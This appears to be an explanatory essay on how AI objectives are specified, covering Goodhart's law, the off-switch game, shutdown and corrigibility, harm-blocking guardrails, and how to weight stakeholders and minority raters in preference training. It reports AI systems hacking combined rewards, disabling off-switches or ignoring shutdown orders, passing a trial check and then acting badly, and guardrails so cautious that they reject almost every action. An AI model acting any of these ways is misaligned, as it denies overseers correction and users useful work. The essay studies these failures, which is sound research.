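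The linear problem arises when developers train a language model on a fixed weighted sum of several rewards. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes maths training in which the total reward rose while the accuracy of the answers fell, even though accuracy had a positive weight throughout. The model was collecting the rewards for format and length, which were easier to get.

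Concave functions, such as the square root and the logarithm, have diminishing returns, which counteracts neglect by making gains in a neglected term more valuable. *AETDICE* (2026) uses them to combine several objectives in robot simulations. A simulated walker that balanced only speed against energy use tended to collapse, but adding a safety term in this way kept it upright.

A small weight on the wrong thing can also do damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose objective slightly rewards an intermediate point on the way to the goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 but takes 1,000 steps each time, an average of 0.1 per step. If the objective also gives 5 for every step spent at a halfway point, the agent gets 50 times as much reward by staying there forever. Because the reward is linear, the halfway point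 doesn't become less attractive as the total grows.

### Goodhart's law under diminishing returns

A designer may know that an objective is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has argued in a series of posts that an agent can cope with this if its objective includes everything the designer does know.

An agent that knows only that its proxy is imperfect has no reason to act differently. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong considers an agent that believes the true utility is as likely to exceed the proxy as to fall short of it by the same amount. The errors cancel in the expected value, so the agent still maximises the proxy. To change its behaviour, it needs to know something about the direction of the error, such as that pushing the proxy to an extreme usually makes things worse.

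*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* gives an example in which such knowledge changes the result. An agent has 1,000 units to spend on 1,005 variables, and spending x units on a variable raises it to √x. The agent knows five variables that people care about. People also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which.

If the agent maximises only the five known variables, it spends 200 units on each, which raises them to about 14, and leaves the rest at zero. If it instead maximises the expected average of the 105 variables that matter, each unknown variable gets a tenth of a known variable's weight, because it has a one-in-ten chance of mattering. Each variable's value is the square root of the spending on it, so the best spending is proportional to the square of the weight. The agent therefore spends about 67 units on each known variable and 0.67 on each unknown one.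 The unknown variables together receive two-thirds of the budget, even though the agent can't tell which of them matter.

Armstrong then makes some of the unknown variables 40 times as hard to raise. The agent now leaves those close to zero, which is a disaster if human life would be worthless without one of them, so Armstrong changes the objective to the lowest value among the 105 variables that matter. If 40 variables are harder to raise, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of them matters. The agent therefore raises all 1,005 variables to practically the same level, but this caution limits that level to about 0.6.

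When returns don't diminish, neglecting the less likely objective may be the right choice. In Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), a robot assigns a 50.1% probability to an objective that awards one point for each turn in the left square, and a 49.9% probability to one that awards a point for each turn in the right square. The robot goes left and stays there forever. Armstrong notes that a supporter of either objective would have agreed to this plan before knowing which was more likely, because moving back and forth wastes turns.

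If each turn in a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the robot visits both squares infinitely often, but it can take so long to switch that this guarantee has almost no practical value. In Armstrong's example, after n turns in a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(ln n + 1). Ignoring any loss from crossing, the robot spends about 3,000 turns on the left before it first prefers the right if the right-hand objective has a weight of 10%, and about 10^42 turns if the weight is 1%.

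In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski replies to an earlier version of Armstrong's argument. He points out that a weight sets the rate at which the agent trades one objective against another, rather than reserving a share of the resources for each. If the true objective has a weight below one half, the agent may choose the worst possible outcome for that objective, because the same outcome may suit all the others. Armstrong answers in the comments that this can happen only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If it drops steeply when a key variable is lost, the agent has a strong reason to protect that variable.

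The answer works only if the drop is steep enough to make up for the small weight. Armstrong also recommends rescaling the candidate objectives so that none counts for more just because its numbers are larger. This limits how steep a drop can be. If every objective runs from 0 to 1, the agent will reduce an objective with a weight of 1% from 1 to 0 if that raises the others by slightly more than 0.01 on average. Diminishing returns then protect the objective only where the resources it needs would add almost nothing to the others.

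An agent could avoid weighting its candidate objectives by maximising the worst result across them. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong objects that such an agent would give up any amount of everything else for a tiny improvement in the worst result. He prefers a weighted mix in which some variables carry severe penalties for falling too low. A commenter defends the worst-case rule for situations with an opponent, such as driving across a field where an enemy chose where to put the landmines.

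None of these rules protects a variable that the objective omits. Armstrong gives the example of an AI system whose target depends only on world GDP and human survival. No formula that combines those two variables will make the system protect human happiness.

### Revising the objective

Since nobody can list every value in advance, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to limit the damage. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its present level, which amounts to an outcome floor at the status quo. Any rise in the proxy is then a real improvement. But the robot would have to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has described to it.

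The human can also keep changing the proxy. At each stage, the human picks the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value gained per unit of resource. On the recommendation site, revenue starts with a sensitivity of 0.5 and well-being starts at 0.07, so revenue and engagement make a sensible first proxy. When all four scores reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the human should stop the robot.

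This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources. A robot that destroys a great deal of well-being for slightly more revenue still raises the proxy, and the only safe policy with such a robot is to switch it off immediately. The human must also update the proxy before the robot has changed the world too much, and the robot must not prevent the update.

### What an off-switch is worth to a robot

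In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot's objective is to maximize the human's utility, but it is unsure how much utility its planned action would bring. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 1 − p and −20 with probability p, and the human knows which. The robot expects

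act at once: 10(1 − p) − 20p

wait: 10(1 − p)

because the human switches it off in the bad cases. Waiting is therefore worth 20p more than acting. Once p is above one third, the robot would rather switch itself off than act, so the comparison is with 0 and the advantage of waiting is 10(1 − p).

| Probability that the action is bad | Act at once | Wait for the human | Advantage of waiting over the next best option |
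|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot gives positive probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. At p = 0 the robot has no reason to keep the switch, because its probabilities imply that the human could only press it by mistake.

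A positive probability is enough only when waiting is free. If asking costs 0.1, the robot asks only when 20p is above 0.1, so p must be above 0.5%. Human error has the same effect. If the human makes the wrong choice 1% of the time, whichever way the truth lies, the advantage of waiting becomes

20p × 0.99 − 10(1 − p) × 0.01

which is also positive only when p is above about 0.5%. A robot that puts p at 0.1% would disable its switch, even though it has not ruled out being wrong. In some cases this is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off-switch.

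A designer could program the robot to keep p above some minimum, but too much doubt makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot with a noisy estimate of what a customer wanted. It produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. Making it more doubtful strengthened its incentive to keep the switch but reduced the value it produced, and the reduction was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

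*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that if the human is only partly rational, the robot must be uncertain or it will disable the switch. But uncertainty isn't sufficient, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, a robot that can learn about the human's utility in some other way might disable the switch, gather that information and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that whether the robot defers depends on both its uncertainty and its other sources of information. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the result assumes a robot already trying to maximise the human's utility, which nobody knows how to build.

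In the simple game, the off-switch has value only for the information it brings about the task. Other designs are meant to make it matter in its own right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of separate utilities is enough to guarantee that an agent accepts shutdown in a version of the game where the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task be independent of each other.

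### When the right hypothesis is missing

An agent can be very uncertain about its objective and still give the true one no weight. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with the example of a sign error in a program.

A system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the system gives each a 50% chance. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, so a system that works properly follows the human's advice. But one system in ten has a programming error that turns the minus into a plus. That system calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human advises. In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and θ is 1, and the result is −50. Even if every other case goes as well as possible, the average is about −1.

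Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. Shutdown is worth 0 to the faulty system and continuing is worth at least 2, so the system ignores an order to shut down. It is correctly uncertain about θ, but it gives zero probability to the formula being wrong. Lindley's fair-coin model failed in the same way.

A small positive weight on the error could have been enough. Suppose the system allows a 1% chance of a sign error and thinks that the human orders a shutdown by mistake one time in 200. The dangerous case, in which the formula is wrong and θ is 1, starts with a probability of 0.5%. A shutdown order is 200 times likelier in that case than in the others, so it raises the probability to about 50%. The system now values continuing at roughly

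0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × 28 = −11

where 28 is the average of 2 and 54, and it shuts down. If it had allowed only a 0.1% chance of a sign error, the order would have raised the dangerous case to about 9% and the system would have carried on.

Carey doubts that programmers can foresee every such error, and prefers a small, separately verified module that forces the system to obey a shutdown order. In the example, the human can then get 1 from each working system and 0 from each faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty system may avoid the situations in which the button works. Rewarding it for shutting down can make it shut down when nobody wants it to. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing also fails if it can gain even slightly by avoiding the button.

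An agent might instead check whether any of its hypotheses fits. Suppose a person pushes a robot arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot's two hypotheses concern only how far the cup should be from the table and from a laptop. The push has a probability of 0.2% under one hypothesis and 0.1% under the other. Bayes' rule doubles the odds in favour of the first, even though the push was very unlikely under both.

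Bobu and colleagues address this problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Their robot estimates how well its best hypotheses explain what the person did, and learns less from the input when the fit is poor. This partly substitutes for a catch-all hypothesis. An earlier paper, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), reports that such a robot drew far fewer wrong lessons from irrelevant corrections and still learned well from relevant ones.

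The method keeps the robot from learning something false, but it doesn't identify the missing feature, so the robot won't learn to keep the cup upright. The robot may also discount a correction when the person is trying to teach it something new. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which a system that modifies itself might delete concepts such as consent or deception because they seem to add nothing to its reward. Human corrections that involve those concepts would then look like noise. When a correction fits poorly, it is therefore better for the robot to stop and ask than to ignore the person.

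A check can also fail for the same reason as the system it checks. Carey describes a proposal in which the system obeys for a trial period and then acts on its own only if it has predicted the human's choices accurately. If its model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the human always picks the good one, the system predicts perfectly and passes, then performs the bad one every time.

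### Acting on the worst plausible theory

Averaging over theories gives a theory with 1% weight only 1% of the influence, even if that theory predicts a catastrophe. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a rule that lets any sufficiently plausible theory block an action. They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The committee can be sure of not underestimating a danger only if it listens to its most worried member, but it can first exclude members whose theories fit the evidence too poorly.

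The rule works as follows:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability, highest first.
2. Choose a cutoff α between 0 and 1. Keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.
3. Ask each remaining theory how likely the proposed action is to cause harm, and take the highest answer.
4. Reject the action if that answer is above a fixed limit.

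Suppose there are four theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of the total down to that theory | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 9.1% | 1% |
| C | 0.9% | 0.9% | 50% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |

The ordinary weighted average gives a probability of harm of about 0.7%. With α = 5%, the rule keeps A and B and gives 1%. With α = 0.5%, it also keeps C and gives 50%. With α = 0.05%, it keeps all four and gives 100%.

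Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule never drops the true theory and therefore never underestimates the danger. The proof works because evidence generated by the true theory seldom counts heavily against it. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 1%, there is at most a 5% chance that its posterior ever falls below 0.05%.

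The guarantee requires the truth to have a positive prior, and its usefulness depends on how large that prior is. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below 0.05% if the prior is 1%, and below one in 20 million if the prior is one in a million. In the example, an α below 0.05% already means treating harm as certain. With an α below one in 20 million, some surviving theory will probably predict disaster from almost anything the agent could do.

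Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The average payout of each arm depended on a hidden pattern of ten ones and zeros, which gave the agent 1,024 equally likely theories at the start. If a payout exceeded a limit, the machine exploded and the game ended. With α close to 0, the rule rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned very little. With α close to 1, the rule rejected hardly anything, and explosions were common. At values in between, the rule did about as well as the ordinary average, sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward and sometimes the reverse. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.005%, which is near the low end of the range, where the agent does almost nothing.

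They list overcaution as an open problem, because a simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. Caution is most useful when the data can't distinguish between theories. For example, one theory may predict when harm occurs and another when the system records it, and the two agree until someone tampers with the records. A low enough α keeps both, so the system can still block the first attempt at tampering if one of the theories counts it as harm.

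*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) develops the idea further. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the probability is too high. When a question's premise has a probability of practically zero, the estimate of what would follow from it is undefined or unreliable. The guardrail can therefore also refuse questions whose premise falls below a probability threshold, which makes the system more cautious.

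*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) changes the guardrail so that it withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with staying silent. A theory that predicts disaster whatever the system does no longer blocks every prediction, because under that theory staying silent is just as dangerous. But log-odds respond to proportional changes, so a prediction that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, and so does one that raises it from one in a million to two in a million. With a limit of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold both, although the first adds 10,000 times as much risk.

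## Guaranteeing every stakeholder a share of the weight

An objective can omit a person as easily as it can omit a value. When an agent acts for several people, such as a family or the users of an AI system, its designers must decide how much weight to give each person.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the standard argument for adding people's utilities together. Suppose that each person's preferences over gambles obey the axioms of expected utility, that the group's preferences do too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum:

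group utility = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't fix the weights, which can be zero or even negative. A stronger condition rules this out by requiring the group to prefer A to B whenever at least one member prefers A and no member prefers B. If Ben's weight were zero, the group would be indifferent to a change that helped only him and hurt nobody, which would violate the condition. Cromwell's rule similarly excludes zero probability for any hypothesis that could be true. Neither rule sets a minimum above zero, so a weight of one in a trillion is still allowed.

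A person's weight can become tiny without anyone intending it. Garrabrant (2022) explains in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* that a person's preferences don't determine the units of their utility. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 1,000 describes the same preferences but makes him count 1,000 times as much when utilities are added up. Somebody has to choose the units, and a careless choice can leave a person with almost no influence, just as a low weight would.

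Requiring a policy to be Pareto-optimal does not guarantee every stakeholder a share of the weight either. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that a policy can meet this standard by maximising one person's utility with no regard for the other's.

### How weight moves to the better predictor

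Critch also found that weights which start out equal may have to drift apart. Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch considered two principals, meaning people on whose behalf a machine acts, who disagree about the facts as well as about what they want. If the machine's policy is to be Pareto-optimal by their own lights, it must judge each principal's interests using that principal's own beliefs, and it must keep changing their weights:

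current weight ∝ starting weight × probability the principal gave to what the machine has observed

The proof has three steps:

1. The machine can choose at random between policies, so the pairs of expected utilities it can offer form a region without dents. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises w₁ × (the first principal's expected utility) + w₂ × (the second's), for some starting weights.
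2. Imagine a coin that lands on the first principal's side with probability w₁. If it does, the world works as that principal believes and that principal's utility is the right one to pursue. Otherwise both are as the second principal has them. Expected utility in this imaginary world equals the sum in step 1.
3. The best policy in the imaginary world updates its belief about the coin by Bayes' rule, which gives the formula above.

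The machine has to act as though the coin were real, even though it is fictional. Suppose two principals start with equal weights, and the first gives each event the machine observes a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.5. Each event multiplies the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

| Events observed | Ratio of weights | Second principal's share |
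|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 36% |
| 5 | 19 to 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 357 to 1 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 127,000 to 1 | 0.0008% |

Even if two of the 20 events had gone the other way, so that the first principal had given those outcomes a probability of only 0.1, the ratio would still be about 1,600 to 1. A principal who gave zero probability to something the machine then observed would lose all weight permanently.

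The events don't have to be related to the principals' interests. Someone who is bad at forecasting oil prices can lose their say over how a shared machine runs a hospital. A permanent minimum weight of 5% would stop the decline from the sixth event on.

### Why both would have agreed to it

The problem with the floor is that both principals would have rejected it before the first event. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. If it always splits the cake in half, each gets 20.

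No fixed weights can produce this bet. With a weight of r on Alice, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. Splitting scores highest whenever r is between one third and two thirds. Outside that range, the same person gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

In the example, the shifting rule leaves Bob with a weight of 10% after a red cake, so a floor of 10% changes nothing and Bob still gets no cake. Any floor above one third protects Bob by making the robot split the red cake, but the robot then splits a green cake too. Both stakeholders therefore expect 20 from the start, instead of 27 under the deal they both wanted.

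One reply is that this kind of agreement deserves less respect than it seems to. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two trades. In the first, one person prefers apples, another prefers bananas, and they swap. In the second, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one third, and they bet a dollar each on it. In both trades, both people expect to be better off. But the bet depends on Ann and Bill holding different beliefs about oil, which can't both be right, while the swap depends only on different tastes, which don't require anyone to be mistaken.

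Gilboa and colleagues therefore count a change as an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it and they would all still prefer it under at least one shared belief. Their test allows people with different beliefs to share risks. A computer scientist who is 90% confident that a start-up will succeed can sell half the profits to an investor who gives it a 30% chance, because both would want the deal if they both put the chance at 90%.

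The cake bet fails the test. For any shared probability p that the cake is red, Alice expects 30p and Bob expects 30(1 − p), for a total of 30. Splitting the cake gives them a total of 40. An observer with any single probability would therefore expect the bet to lose a quarter of the value, and would see no harm in a floor that prevents it. However, Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people who don't have definite probabilities.

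Another reply is that Critch assumes each principal knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees after taking them into account. If Alice merely had better data, the rule takes weight from Bob for being uninformed. Critch suggests that one principal might give up some control in return for the other's information, but leaves the design of such a trade as an open problem.

The loser may also not keep to the agreement. Critch and Russell note that a contract of this kind works only if the principals remain willing to uphold it after its bets are settled. Their main motive was to make sharing an AI system more attractive to rival nations than racing to build separate ones. A nation whose weight has fallen to one in 127,000 gains almost nothing by staying in, so the winner too may want a floor on the loser's weight, to keep its partner in the agreement. Some people affected by the outcome, such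 as the principals' children, never agreed to the contract at all.

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) collects several methods that maximise the expected logarithm of some quantity. One is Kelly betting, in which a gambler sizes bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth and so never stakes everything on an uncertain outcome. If Alice and Bob valued cake by its logarithm and the robot could cut it anywhere, Alice would get 90% of a red cake and Bob 10%. This saves Bob from losing everything on one event, but it doesn't guarantee him a minimum share. After 20 events like those in the table, the second principal's share would be one part in 127,000.

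### What each protection guarantees

Rules for protecting people produce very different results. Suppose Nadia and Omar share 100 hours of an assistant's time. Each hour is worth 9 to Nadia and 1 to Omar.

| Rule | Omar's hours | Nadia's benefit | Omar's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum, equal weights | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Largest sum, minimum weight of 10% each | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Largest sum, minimum benefit of 20 each | 20 | 720 | 20 |
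| Largest sum, minimum of 20% of the hours each | 20 | 720 | 20 |
| Nash product | 50 | 450 | 50 |
| Maximin | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The minimum weight doesn't help Omar, who already has a weight of 50% and would need more than 90% to get a single hour. Maximizing a linear sum gives him either all the hours or none, as with the two values in the previous section.

The minimum benefit is an outcome floor. The minimum share of hours is a selection floor, an idea from research on fair bandits, in which an algorithm must select every option at least a set fraction of the time. A hiring platform could use one to keep showing every qualified applicant. A selection floor resembles the random trials of an epsilon-greedy agent, but it exists for fairness, so it doesn't fade as the agent learns. Here it reduces total benefit by 160 units for every 100 hours, indefinitely. If Omar's hours become half as useful,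 the selection floor still gives him 20 hours, which now help him only as much as 10 did before, while the outcome floor raises his hours to 40.

Maximin makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. It takes 810 from Nadia to give Omar 90.

The Nash product, from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, multiplies together each person's gain over what they would get without an agreement. The rule is to choose the option with the largest product. The product is zero if anyone gains nothing, so whenever everyone can gain, the chosen option gives everyone some gain. Under this rule, a minimum weight also affects the outcome. If Omar's gain has a weight of 5% and Nadia's has 95%, maximising the weighted product gives Omar exactly five hours.

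Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a formula that connects these rules. They add up

weight × u^ρ/ρ

over all the people, where u is a person's benefit and ρ sets how strongly the rule favours those who have least. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary sum. At ρ = 0 they replace the power with a logarithm, which gives the Nash product. At ρ = −1, Omar would get 75 hours. They prove that once ρ is negative enough, the maximin choice wins whatever the weights are, provided that every weight is positive and only one choice is best for the worst-off person. At that extreme a positive weight is all the protection anyone needs.

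The rules also need different information. Garrabrant lists three things that are hard to determine: how likely you should think you are to be each person if you forgot who you were, the zero point of each person's utility, and its units. The sum needs the probabilities and the units, and maximin needs the zero points and the units. The Nash product is the only one of the three rules that doesn't need the units, which are the hardest to justify.

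Garrabrant proves that if everyone can gain at once, the units can always be chosen to make the sum and maximin agree, and that the option they agree on is the Nash solution. In the example, this means measuring each person's benefit as a fraction of what the Nash solution gives them. An hour is then worth 1/50 to both Nadia and Omar, so every division has the same sum, and an equal division gives the worst-off person the most.

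The zero point matters, though, and *Geometric UDT* uses it to provide a guarantee. The essay treats rival hypotheses about what humans value as the parties to a bargain. Suppose an AI system thinks it equally likely that humans value rainbows or puppies. Making rainbows scores 100 if humans value rainbows, and making puppies scores 90 if they value puppies. The system could find out which is true within three seconds. But suppose also that the score under each hypothesis counts what the system would have done had the other been true just as much as what it actually does. Always making rainbows then has an expected score of 100, while making whatever humans turn out to value has an expected score of 95. A system that commits in advance to the plan with the highest expected score will therefore make rainbows even if it learns that humans value puppies.

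The proposed remedy starts from what each hypothesis would get if a system simply learned the answer and acted on it. It then maximises the product of the gains above that fallback, with no hypothesis allowed to end up below it. Without this floor, a plan chosen in advance for the best average result could leave one party with nothing, as in the cake example.

### Minority groups in preference training

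Developers of language models face this problem when they train on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A single reward model learns the average preference across raters. If 80% of raters prefer the longer of two answers 90% of the time, and the rest prefer it 10% of the time, the reward model predicts that people prefer it 74% of the time, and the language model learns to write long answers for everybody.

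Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a lower bound on the mismatch between a single reward model and a group's preferences. The bound rises as the group's share of the data falls and as its preferences become more distinctive. In their film review example, most raters wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

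Their alternative has two stages. The first learns several reward models by repeatedly assigning each rater to the model that best explains that rater's choices and then retraining the models. The second trains the language model to maximise the lowest score any group gives it. In an experiment with two groups, one supplying twice as much data as the other, a model trained on a single reward won 55.6% of comparisons as judged by one group's preferences and 48.9% by the other's. The maximin version won 57.8% and 55.6%, so in this case protecting the worse-served group did not lower the other group's win rate.

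*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) finds a similar problem in GRPO, which scores each answer against the average of its group of samples. Suppose a model's answers usually earn 0.8 from majority users and 0.3 from minority users. If both are averaged together, an unusually good answer for a minority user that earns 0.5 can fall below the average, and training then makes such answers rarer. The paper's method compares each answer only with others judged by the same kind of preference, so the 0.5 answer is above average and training reinforces it.

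Ding and colleagues ask whose opinions a developer should pay to collect. An AI model guesses how each person would compare two answers, and human labels replace only some of the guesses. They score how well the data represent a person as 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels. The model's guesses are less accurate for some people, so human labels are worth more for them.

Their algorithm picks one question at a time, favouring questions where the guess is probably wrong and people who have a low current score or belong to a group the developer has marked as important. In the main experiments, they set ρ to −5 and gave the marked group double weight. Removing the same amount of error then counts about 4.2 times as much for a person with a score of 0.6 as for one with 0.9, so someone the data represent badly can rank ahead of a member of the marked group.

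The experiments used collections of role-played personas with synthetic preferences and a model with four billion parameters. Human labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training only on AI guesses and training only on true labels, measured by how well the trained model predicted preferences. The method also did better than using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen comparisons. These results are averages over personas, so some personas may have gained little, although the labels themselves did improve for the worst-represented tenth. Real people's preferences may also be harder to guess than those of computer-generated personas.

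Maximising the average can leave a group below an acceptable minimum even when the budget could have met every group's minimum. Ding and colleagues also prove that, in such cases, some set of positive weights makes an allocation that meets every minimum score at least as high as any other. But allocations that miss a minimum may score equally high, so a developer who cares about the minimums should check directly that they are met.

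### Beings whose moral standing is uncertain

All these rules start from a list of claimants, and a being that isn't on the list gets zero weight. It is often unclear who belongs on the list. For example, people disagree about whether crabs or insects feel anything, and about whether AI systems ever could.

In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023), the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue from two premises. The first is that people owe at least some moral consideration to any being that, given the evidence, has a non-negligible chance of being conscious. The second is that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. For the sake of argument, they treat one in a thousand as non-negligible. Consciousness might require features such as a body, a biological substrate or particular ways of processing information. They argue that putting the chance below one in a thousand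 takes surprising confidence that several of these features are both necessary for consciousness and out of reach for AI systems by 2030.

The argument combines a positive prior on moral standing with a threshold, so a being whose chance of having moral standing is clearly negligible may still count for nothing. It doesn't settle how much consideration a being above the threshold should get. A natural answer is to multiply the being's interests by the probability that it has any. For example, if a being has a one in a thousand chance of being conscious, a £1 precaution that would prevent £500 worth of harm to it isn't worth taking, because the expected benefit is 50 pence. If the precaution would prevent £5,000 worth of harm, the expected benefit is £5 and it is worth taking.

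The rule becomes demanding when there are many beings. A million AI systems, each with one chance in a thousand of mattering as much as a person, would together count for as much as a thousand people, and a billion would count for as much as a million people. Because software is easy to copy, the number of possible claimants could grow much faster than anyone's ability to investigate them.

One critic, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, worries about mistakes in both directions when an AI system's moral standing is disputed. Giving such systems full rights might sacrifice real human interests for things that feel nothing, while withholding those rights might wrong beings that matter as much as people do. Another critic, Jonathan Birch, is wary in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) of multiplying by probabilities that nobody can estimate well. He would ask whether a being might realistically be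 sentient and, if so, let citizen panels decide which precautions are proportionate.

Evidence may also be slow to correct an initial guess. A language model trained on human writing will describe feelings whether or not it has any, so its descriptions hardly change the odds that it does. A small prior on a flood is harmless partly because a river gauge will soon show whether it was too small. Consciousness has no comparable measurement, so a weight of one in a thousand may remain far too high or far too low for decades.

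### How claimants exploit a guarantee

A guaranteed share gives people a reason to claim more than one. Suppose ten claimants have equal weights and each has a guaranteed minimum of 5%. One of them registers under ten names. There are now 19 claimants, whose minimums take up 95% of the weight. The one with ten names gets at least 50%. If the ten names also divide the person's original weight between them, the formula for a standing floor gives these results:

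| | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant who splits | 10% | 50.5% |
| Each of the other nine | 10% | 5.5% |

The Nash product is just as vulnerable. If Omar poses as ten people when sharing the assistant with Nadia, the product has eleven factors. It is largest when all eleven claimed users get equal hours, so Omar's total rises from 50 to 91.

Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding near-copies of an option can't change which kind of option wins. Weighted averages have a similar property as long as the copies share the original's weight. For example, replacing a forecaster of weight 10% with ten identical forecasters of weight 1% each leaves both the arithmetic and the geometric average unchanged. Lee and colleagues list invariance to cloning among their framework's properties. Guaranteeing each claimant a minimum weight breaks this property,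 because each copy receives its own minimum.

But independence from clones is the wrong goal if the copies are separate people. A million voters who want the same thing should count for more than one voter who wants it. The designer can't tell from preferences alone whether there are a million voters or one voter copied many times, so the designer has to check identities. This is routine for citizens and shareholders but much harder for anonymous accounts, and for copies of an AI system it isn't clear what to check.

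Claimants can also misreport what they want. Garrabrant illustrates this with two characters from *Sesame Street*. Cookie Monster gets enormous utility from every cookie, so a rule that maximises total utility gives him nearly everything. Oscar the Grouch hates everything and can barely be made happier, so maximin gives nearly everything to him. A person who knows the rule can imitate whichever character it favours. The table shows how many of the 100 hours Omar gets if he exaggerates or understates what an hour is worth to him.

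| Rule | Omar reports 0.25 per hour | Omar reports 1 (true) | Omar reports 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Minimum benefit of 20 each | 80 | 20 | 98 |
| Minimum of 20% of the hours each | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Nash product | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Maximin | 97 | 90 | 8 |

Stakeholders' reports don't affect the selection floor, but the 60 hours it leaves unassigned still go to whoever claims to value them most. Changing the units doesn't affect which option the Nash product selects, because it multiplies every option's product by the same number. But a stakeholder can gain by misreporting the zero point, which is the benefit they would get without an agreement. If Omar convinces the others that his is 20, his share rises from 50 hours to 60. Critch expects negotiators to exaggerate their alternatives in this way and to misstate their beliefs.

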